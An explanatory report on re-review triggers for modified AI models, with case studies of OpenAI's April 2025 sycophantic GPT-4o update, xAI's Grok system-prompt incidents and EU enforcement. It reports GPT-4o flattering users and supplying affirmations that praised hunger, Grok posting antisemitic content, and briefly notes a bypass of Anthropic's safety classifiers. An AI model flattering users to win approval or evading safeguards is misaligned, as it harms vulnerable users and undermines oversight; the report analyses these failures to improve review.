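# When a modified or retrained AI model must be reviewed again

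## How AI models change after review, and what a re-review trigger is

A re-review is a new assessment, approval, notification or published report that becomes due because an AI model, or the product around it, has changed since its last review. A trigger is the condition that makes the re-review due, which may be an amount of computing, a new purpose, a measured shift in behaviour or a date. Both laws and AI companies' own safety policies contain triggers. Triggers matter because an AI product rarely stays the same after testing. Its developer trains it further, rewrites its instructions or replaces it with a successor, and other companies adapt copies for their own customers.

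The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of general-purpose AI into stages. In pre-training, developers spend weeks or months training the model on enormous amounts of text, images or audio. They then refine it in post-training and turn it into a product in integration. After release, they monitor and update it, with no fixed end date. These updates include fine-tuning the model and connecting it to databases of recent facts, which avoids the cost of repeating pre-training. A review covers the model at only one point in this process.

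### What can change

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. Developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, during training, and the mildest way to change a model is to use a different checkpoint from the same run. For one experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a small language model for about 95,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 5,000 to 10,000 steps, and put each checkpoint through the same later training. That single run gave them a series of models with the same architecture but different weights.

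Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on extra data, such as radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Merging blends the weights of several models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers an openly documented family of language models, describes running one phase of training twice in parallel, merging the results and running evaluations before choosing the final checkpoints. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It needs little or no training, but it slightly changes nearly every weight.

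The product can also change while the model's weights stay the same. Operators place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation and can edit them in minutes. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a passage about US export controls from the system prompt for Anthropic's model Claude. The controls had suspended two of the company's models that June, after Claude's training data ended, so the model's only information about these events comes from the passage, which also includes instructions for discussing them. Operators can add tools, such as a web browser, or swap the documents that the model draws on. They can also give "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before answering, more computing time per question so that they can solve harder problems. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European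 Commission's research centre, gives this extra computing as one reason why the amount of computing spent on pre-training has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

Developers can also change a product's safeguards, which include filters on inputs and outputs and the thresholds at which the product refuses. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request, such as a question about cybersecurity, an older model answers instead of Fable. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past these safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also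 blocks more harmless coding requests than before. US government testers examined both the old and new safeguards, so the change was re-reviewed even though Anthropic's account mentions no retraining of Fable 5 itself.

An AI system can change even when its software stays the same. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on changes to AI under European law, lists a system's move from supporting a decision to making it as a relevant change.

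### Model and system

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. These examples are clear, but lawyers have had trouble with cases in between, and Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there was no common dividing line between models and systems.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, then proposed a boundary between model and system in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. Under their definition, the model is every component of the system that consists of trained parameters, plus the architecture that puts those parameters to use. This includes the weights and any adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights that some forms of fine-tuning produce. It excludes the system prompt, any database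 the model consults, and the "temperature" setting that governs how much chance enters its choice of words. A filter is part of the model if it is a trained network, but not if it is a set of hand-written rules.

The distinction between changing a model and changing the system around it matters because legal duties apply to one or the other. A rule about models does not cover a prompt edit, however much the edit alters the answers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company can avoid a re-review by steering a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, getting much the same effect, and arguing that it has not modified the model enough for the rule to apply. A remedy can also change the service when the problem lies in the model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model behind it, and OpenAI restored the service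 after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that those remedies applied to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model's weights.

Engineers have less reason to care how a change is classified. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI inside companies, recommends running an evaluation for every prompt change and re-testing every prompt when the model changes. When both are changing, it advises testing the new model with the old prompts before changing the prompts.

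### Measuring a change in training compute

Several triggers rest on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For large language models in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb:

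C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter requires per token, about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Its pre-training compute was therefore 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5.5 × 10^12), or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

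Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change P, so by the formula, its compute as a fraction of the original training compute is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of original training tokens. Ten million tokens of new text, the length of perhaps a hundred novels, would add about two millionths to that Olmo model's training compute.

The formula fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model must also generate the answers that get scored. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that generating answers took most of the time and energy in this stage for the Olmo 3 family. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14%. *Olmo 3* (2025) reported that pre-training still took most of the team's chip hours, but post-training took a non-trivial share.

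Convention partly determines what counts toward the total computing used to train a model. The European Commission includes the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, even data it throws away, and the computing used to train any weights the developer merges in. It excludes evaluations and the training of the teacher model in distillation, so a student model can gain considerable ability from its teacher while adding little to the declared total. Estimates may be off by 30%.

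Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders, such as the firms that rent out the chips, can check it. They do not want it to determine which precautions a developer must take, since it is only a crude proxy for risk. They would also leave fine-tuning out of the count because re-measuring a model after every round is impractical, though they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A re-review trigger based on their count could therefore miss large improvements. It would also miss changes that use no training compute, such as a new system prompt, a looser filter or more time to think.

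### The parts of a trigger

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys an AI tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The tool has passed the assessment that European law requires for that purpose. Later, the personnel department might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications or lower the shortlist cut-off on a settings page that the vendor provides, or the vendor might replace the language model inside the tool with a newer one. A rule has to specify five things to determine which of these changes requires a re-review.

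A re-review trigger needs a baseline, which is the reviewed version that the changed one is compared with. Suppose each retraining costs the tool one percentage point of accuracy for older applicants, and a loss of three points triggers a new assessment. The third retraining sets off the trigger if the baseline is the version originally assessed, but no retraining ever does if the baseline is always the previous version. The vendor also partly controls the baseline, because it decides how broad the first assessment is and which later changes to describe in it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that both the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration exempt certain changes that a maker planned in advance and had assessed with the product. CERRE notes that most general-purpose chat systems have no such assessment to use as a baseline.

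A re-review trigger must also specify what to compare, such as compute, accuracy, purpose or the kinds of people affected. This choice determines which changes the rule can detect. For example, lowering the shortlist cut-off changes who gets an interview without changing any weights, code or training data, so a rule that compares only those would miss it.

The threshold is how much of that quantity triggers a re-review. It can be a number, which is predictable but encourages people to stop just short of it, or a word such as "substantial", which someone has to interpret. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes "material" for AI in government agencies and defines it as having a significant effect on outcomes, reasoning or the people affected.

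Somebody must also judge whether a change requires a new review. The developer knows the most about the change but also has the most to lose if a review is required. Outsiders may not know that a change was made. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic faced a wave of complaints after quietly rolling out changes to its programming tool Claude Code that developers said had made it worse.

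Last, the rule has to specify what happens when a change meets the threshold. The heaviest consequence is a new approval before the changed version may go on sale. Lighter ones are a repeat of the original tests, a notice to a regulator or an updated document. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would have an agency update its file on the system, give notice and explain the expected effect. Rule-makers need to set the threshold and the consequence together, because a very low threshold is reasonable if it triggers only a one-page notice, but not if it triggers a year of trials.

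A trigger can fail by missing a dangerous change or by forcing a re-review of a harmless one. CERRE gives an example of how a dangerous change might be missed in a hospital. A vendor follows a plan it declared in advance to recalibrate a tool that scores patients' risk before surgery, and the tool improves. A second vendor's ward alarm system, which uses those scores to set its sensitivity, may now perform worse even though nobody has altered it. Neither product on its own has changed enough to require a new assessment.

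*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI in government. That requirement would also delay repairs such as Fable 5's new classifier. By contrast, *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for makers of medical AI, treats any modification as a new version of the model. This is workable because the maker only has to apply its original measures again, not rebuild the whole evaluation.

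Lowering a re-review threshold reduces missed dangerous changes in exchange for more unnecessary reviews only if the quantity it measures tracks the danger. A compute threshold set at any level will miss a harmful prompt edit, and lowering it only triggers reviews of more harmless fine-tunes.

### Five example changes

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model on 20 trillion tokens with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to bring it under the rules for the largest models. The developer has tested the model, published a report on the tests, and now offers it in a chat product and to other companies. Each of the five examples below starts from this point and makes one change.

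1. The developer continues the same training run for another 5% of the original compute, 10^25 FLOP, and releases the later checkpoint. The method and the purpose stay the same.

2. An insurance company fine-tunes the model on ten million tokens of its own correspondence and offers the result to its customers under its own brand. This costs about half a millionth of the original compute, and the original developer may never see the outcome.

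3. The developer adds a reinforcement-learning stage that strengthens the kinds of answers users rate highly. It costs 1% of the original compute, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and it can shift the model's manner on every subject.

4. The developer adds one sentence to the system prompt of the chat product, telling the model to give its own opinion on disputed political questions where it used to lay out several views. The weights do not change and the training compute is zero. Every new conversation starts with the new instruction.

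5. The developer trains a successor from scratch and serves it under the old product name. Customers' software goes on calling the same name with the same prompts, which makes the switch feel safe, as *AI Assurance* remarks, although a different model may read the same instructions differently.

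## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that most ChatGPT users got by default, then withdrew the replacement within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes this fault, called sycophancy, as tailoring answers to win approval instead of improving them. The update closely resembles the third example change in the previous section, a reinforcement-learning stage that strengthens the kinds of answers users rate highly.

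OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out on 29 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May and gave much more detail about the training and the checks before release.

### What OpenAI changed

To update a ChatGPT model, OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained base model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, using a set of "reward signals" to score the model's answers. Separate signals might reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it.

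The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made the model even more sycophantic, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases.

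OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removed one change at a time. It is therefore uncertain how much of the fault came from the thumbs ratings.

### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI gave no new benchmark results and offered the version only in ChatGPT, not through the interface that outside developers use to build on its models.

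Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Other answers were more worrying. In a test first reported by Bloomberg and recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied sayings that praised hunger. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

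OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the previous version back before paying users did.

The prompt edit was quick but could have only a limited effect. Former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out at the time that fine-tuning had put the sycophancy into the model's weights, so changing the instructions could not remove it. OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly states that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

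### Why the update passed its checks

OpenAI reviewed the April version before releasing it. Most of its standard checks for ChatGPT updates gave good results.

Offline evaluations test a model on prepared prompts, without real users. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. Engineers had made many candidate versions by this point. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety.

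The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Most of these tests were not designed to find the harm that a sycophantic model can do to a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to block launches. It tested for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons, only in models that might be at the frontier of capability.

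In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, which were also among its usual measures in A/B tests. A model that had learned to flatter users would get good thumbs ratings because of the flattery.

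Experienced staff also talked with each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the people who approved the launch could have known what the problem was.

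OpenAI's release process did not include a sycophancy test. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company's researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. Anthropic, a competing developer, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

A few testers had doubts about the update, but its test results were good, and OpenAI launched it because of those results. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' "vibe checks". A sycophancy score would have made the testers' doubts much harder to dismiss.

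The A/B test's baseline may also have hidden part of the problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and one of them was the version released in late March, called GG internally. If the test compared the April update, HH, with GG, it could measure only the sycophancy that HH added.

### What OpenAI told users

The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions improvements in saving memories and in solving scientific and technical problems. It also mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were supposed to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It does not mention the new reward signal. OpenAI later admitted that the notes had contained too little information, and that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

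The same notes list five earlier updates to GPT-4o, in August, September and November 2024 and in January and March 2025. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI also gives a total of five major updates since the model's launch in May 2024, but does not make clear whether that includes April's. The model kept the same name in ChatGPT throughout, although its manner changed. OpenAI said in January that GPT-4o had become more enthusiastic about emojis, and in March that it used fewer.

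Some of these announcements contained very little information. In August 2024 OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not say exactly how the answers differed, because measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. When the March 2025 update came out, Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes for what looked like a significant upgrade were a single tweet. OpenAI's notes now have a longer entry for it.

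### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

On 2 May OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the evidence was indirect or qualitative and A/B test results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try an early "alpha" version. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

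In August 2025, OpenAI published a sycophancy evaluation in the system card for GPT-5, the kind of report on a model's testing that it publishes for big launches. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052. Some improvement on this kind of test was likely because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training. The results from early A/B tests are more persuasive. In a random sample of real answers, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

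Later system cards are less informative about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) has no sycophancy score. It reports tests on mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI added to its pre-release safety review with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Those tests cover some of the same dangers, but a model could pass them and still praise bad business plans. The card doesn't show whether OpenAI still tests for sycophancy internally.

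OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to announce changes. Its release notes record some very small ones, such as a May 2025 edit to GPT-4o's system instructions that helped it call the image generator. In June 2025 OpenAI listed known limitations for an update to ChatGPT's voice mode. But its notes on the 2026 updates to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant mostly consist of a few sentences about better tone and style, and list no limitations. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third. The release notes first mention the change on 4 February, the day OpenAI restored the third setting.

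OpenAI now publishes system cards for some updates that keep a model's name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol released in ChatGPT that August. The July version stayed in use in the programming tool Codex, so two models shared one name, and the card labels them by month. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further documents on October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI sometimes publishes these documents after the update. It changed GPT-5's default version on 3 October 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress, and published the test results on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

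The August 2026 update also tested the promise about blocking launches. OpenAI ran simulated long conversations about self-harm and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. That share fell from 0.967 for the previous default model to 0.901 for the new one, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would investigate the disparity.

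As in April 2025, OpenAI gave results from real users more weight than a warning from another test. This decision was better founded, because this time OpenAI had looked for bad answers among real users as well as answers they liked, and it published the conflicting result. The decision is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to block launches on indirect evidence even when the A/B test looks good.

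### Frequent updates and the case for reviewing them

In April 2025 OpenAI made a modest change to GPT-4o's post-training and kept the model's name, but the update altered the behaviour of a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI treated it as a routine release, with the usual internal checks and a short note to users, and later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Its accounts do not include the amount of computing used, but a review trigger based on training compute would probably have missed the change.

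There is still a good case for letting developers release small updates often. OpenAI's first repair in April was itself an update, an edit to the system prompt made the same day the company recognised the problem. A rule requiring outside approval for every change would have needed an exception for such repairs. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

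Updates can also make a model safer. OpenAI developed its October 2025 update with more than 170 mental health experts, and by its own measure the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. GPT-5.5 Instant's score in the simulated self-harm conversations rose from 0.839 at launch to 0.967 after an update in June 2026. A review lasting months would have left users with the worse versions in the meantime. OpenAI also argues that some faults, especially subtle changes in tone, become apparent only in real use.

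Quick repair works only if someone notices the fault and objects. Vocal users objected to HH, the April version, because its flattery was extreme, yet people in the A/B test had liked it. Milder sycophancy lasted longer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back only as far as GG, the March version, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Company leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GPT-5, which was less validating, did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

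Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and the reporting does not establish that sycophancy caused each crisis. The cases suggest that a fault too mild to cause a public outcry can still be serious.

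A review could have caught the April fault without taking months. OpenAI had a working sycophancy test by August, and it could have let its hands-on testers hold back a release until someone had investigated their doubts. A short set of behavioural tests for every update, with a longer review when scores get worse or testers object, would keep releases almost as fast. The tests would also need a fixed baseline older than GG, because GG was already sycophantic.

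## Changes to xAI's Grok: system prompts in 2025 and new features in 2026

A system prompt edit caused a scandal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, less than three weeks after OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to make it flatter people less. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use privately or by tagging @grok on Musk's social network X to get a public reply. Grok had problems at least three times in 2025 after changes to its instructions, in February, May and July. A photo-editing feature caused further trouble starting at the end of that year, and the European Union already had a re-review rule for such features.

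### The May 2025 edit

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. For a few hours, the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that one of the questions came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics.

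xAI said that the edit had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had broken company policy, as IT-Online reported. It did not publish the wording or explain how it had undone the change, though deleting the instruction would have been enough. xAI also did not name the person responsible. It already had a code review process for prompt changes, and Neowin reported that whoever made the edit had circumvented it. So at least one person could rewrite the instructions for every public Grok reply without a colleague's agreement. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

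The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not alter a prompt without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock for faults that automated systems missed. Of the major AI companies that reporters checked for *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few that made their prompts public.

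### The July 2025 instructions

Over the 4 July weekend xAI edited the published prompt so that Grok would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok was praising Hitler, generalising about people with Jewish surnames and calling itself "MechaHitler". In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) linked this behaviour to the new instruction.

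xAI blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated some code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that runs before the model receives a question. The update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. One of them, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another concerned the tone and context of the post that Grok was answering. xAI said the result was that Grok took its lead from existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

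The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then deleted antisemitic posts and paused Grok's public replies, although people could still talk to it privately. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published a new prompt.

xAI didn't describe this update as unauthorised, and its account gives no sign that anyone intended the effect. It also doesn't settle how much the published "politically incorrect" line contributed, since that line was only a few days old when the posts appeared. Nobody outside the company could rerun Grok with one instruction and without the other.

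### How the instructions changed Grok's behaviour

Each time someone sends Grok a message, software combines the standing instructions, often some material from X, and the message itself into a single text for the model. An edit to the instructions therefore takes effect for every user with their next message, without changing the weights or using any training compute. xAI said the cause of the July fault was independent of the underlying language model.

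The text that reaches the model can also change without an edit to the prompt file. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, xAI's public collection consists of templates, which the company's software fills in. The July fault was in that kind of surrounding software. A re-review trigger that compared successive versions of the prompt file would have caught the "politically incorrect" edit but missed the update that xAI blamed.

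Training still matters because it determines what behavior an instruction can bring out, so the same sentence might have done little harm in another model's system prompt. Musk complained on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, Maginative reported.

### Whether xAI's remedies held

The July posts came less than two months after xAI's promises. The July instructions stayed live for 16 hours, while the May edit had lasted only a few, so either the monitoring missed the fault or xAI was slow to act on it. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the 7 July update. Either a reviewer overlooked the old instructions, or nobody reviewed the update and the new checks applied to prompts but not to the code that assembles them.

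Publishing the system prompts worked better and let journalists find the "politically incorrect" line, but it failed in the most important case. Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the "tell it like it is" instruction and did not find it. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

A few days later, xAI did document a prompt change properly. When people asked the new model, Grok 4, for its surname, it had been searching the web and finding the "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked for its opinion, it had been looking up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI edited the prompt to require independent analysis and posted the change on GitHub, where Willison (2025) could read the new line.

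### A duty to assess new features before launch

These remedies were all voluntary. The European Union's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) contains a binding re-review rule that applies whether or not anybody has retrained a model. It covers "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, at least once a year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. According to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*, the platform sends its report to the Commission and the national regulator as soon as it is finished, and publishes a version within three months of an independent audit.

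A platform has to study the risks and take measures against them, but it does not need the Commission's approval to launch. The platform is also the first to judge whether an impact is "critical", and it does so by comparison with its own earlier assessment. A company that has rated a danger as low will find it easier to conclude that a new feature does not affect that danger much.

The Commission first enforced the duty to assess risks before launch in 2024, against TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain that April without the required risk assessment. On 22 April, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later and later promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU. The Commission closed the case after 105 days, according to its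 *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

TikTok maintained that it had made a preliminary assessment before the launch. Mateescu's request for that document, *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, gives its title, which numbers it as the second "Critical Impact Risk Assessment" of 2023–2024. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that even a constantly changing platform rarely triggers such an assessment.

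### The Commission's case over Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. Some of the photographs were of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the time, and its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

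The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, and whether it submitted the required separate report on the functions with a critical impact before deploying them. The Commission suspects X of these failures but has not made findings. It also widened an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. In September 2025, the Commission had asked X about the antisemitic posts, according to the full announcement reprinted by IT-Online.

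Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, even though X had been building it into the platform since 2024. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that, because of the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, each version of the chatbot is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the Act also covers. If that is right, X missed the yearly assessments of Grok as well as the one due before launch.

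xAI announced restrictions on image generation in January. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which drew on an investigation by Wired. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, has told investors that inquiries into such images could cost it access to some markets, as reported in The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026).

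The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened, and the Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted remedies from X in July, but these concern a separate case in which X had received a €120 million fine.

Cases about risk assessments can take much longer than TikTok Lite's did. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which criticises Meta's assessment of scam advertisements, came out more than two and a half years after the proceedings began. Fines for a breach can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission will also punish a poor assessment, not only a missing one. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, and Sarah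 K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of studying its own service. A fine years later is a weak substitute for an assessment that was meant to be done before the launch.

### The five example changes under the Act

The Act is starting to apply to chatbots directly. The Commission has added ChatGPT to its list of very large services, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company. For the five example changes, we assume that the chat product is on that list too.

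The duty would not apply to the insurer's fine-tune, because an insurer's customer service is not a very large platform. Review of the later checkpoint could probably wait until the yearly assessment, because the checkpoint adds no function. Review of the reinforcement-learning stage could probably wait too, even though that stage might change answers on every subject.

The prompt edit that has the model give its own political opinions is a harder case. Its impact might well be critical, because the risks listed in the Act include harm to freedom of information and media pluralism. But the trigger applies to "functionalities", and one new sentence of instructions is probably not one. The Commission's questions about the antisemitic posts show that it is interested in such faults, but they don't show that it expects an assessment before each edit.

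A new model released under the old name is the change most likely to trigger a new review, especially if the model can do something its predecessor could not, such as alter photographs. The Commission's interest in X's new recommender system suggests that replacing the system behind an existing feature can matter. The EU AI Act has its own test for changes to high-risk systems, and that test can apply even when the model's weights stay the same.

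### Whether prompts change too often to review

xAI changed Grok's instructions at least four times between 4 and 15 July 2025, counting the accidental change and the repairs. No regulator could hold a consultation on each. Approval in advance would also have delayed the repair of the July fault, as it would have delayed OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o. This is a good argument against outside approval of every edit, but it doesn't count for much against cheaper kinds of review. xAI could also stop the harm without editing anything, by switching off public replies.

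Logging each edit takes almost no effort. To be useful, the log must automatically record the instructions the model actually receives, including any that code inserts. Some companies will object that publishing prompts helps people get around them. Those companies could keep the log private and show it to a regulator on request, though users have often extracted secret prompts anyway. In the May and July incidents, a log would have let outsiders date the changes and check xAI's explanations, though it would not have prevented either incident.

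In the May incident, somebody bypassed xAI's existing review process. If software had blocked any prompt that a second employee hadn't approved, that person would have needed an accomplice or a security flaw. Two-person approval might not have stopped the July update, because a colleague could have read the code and approved it without noticing that it revived old instructions.

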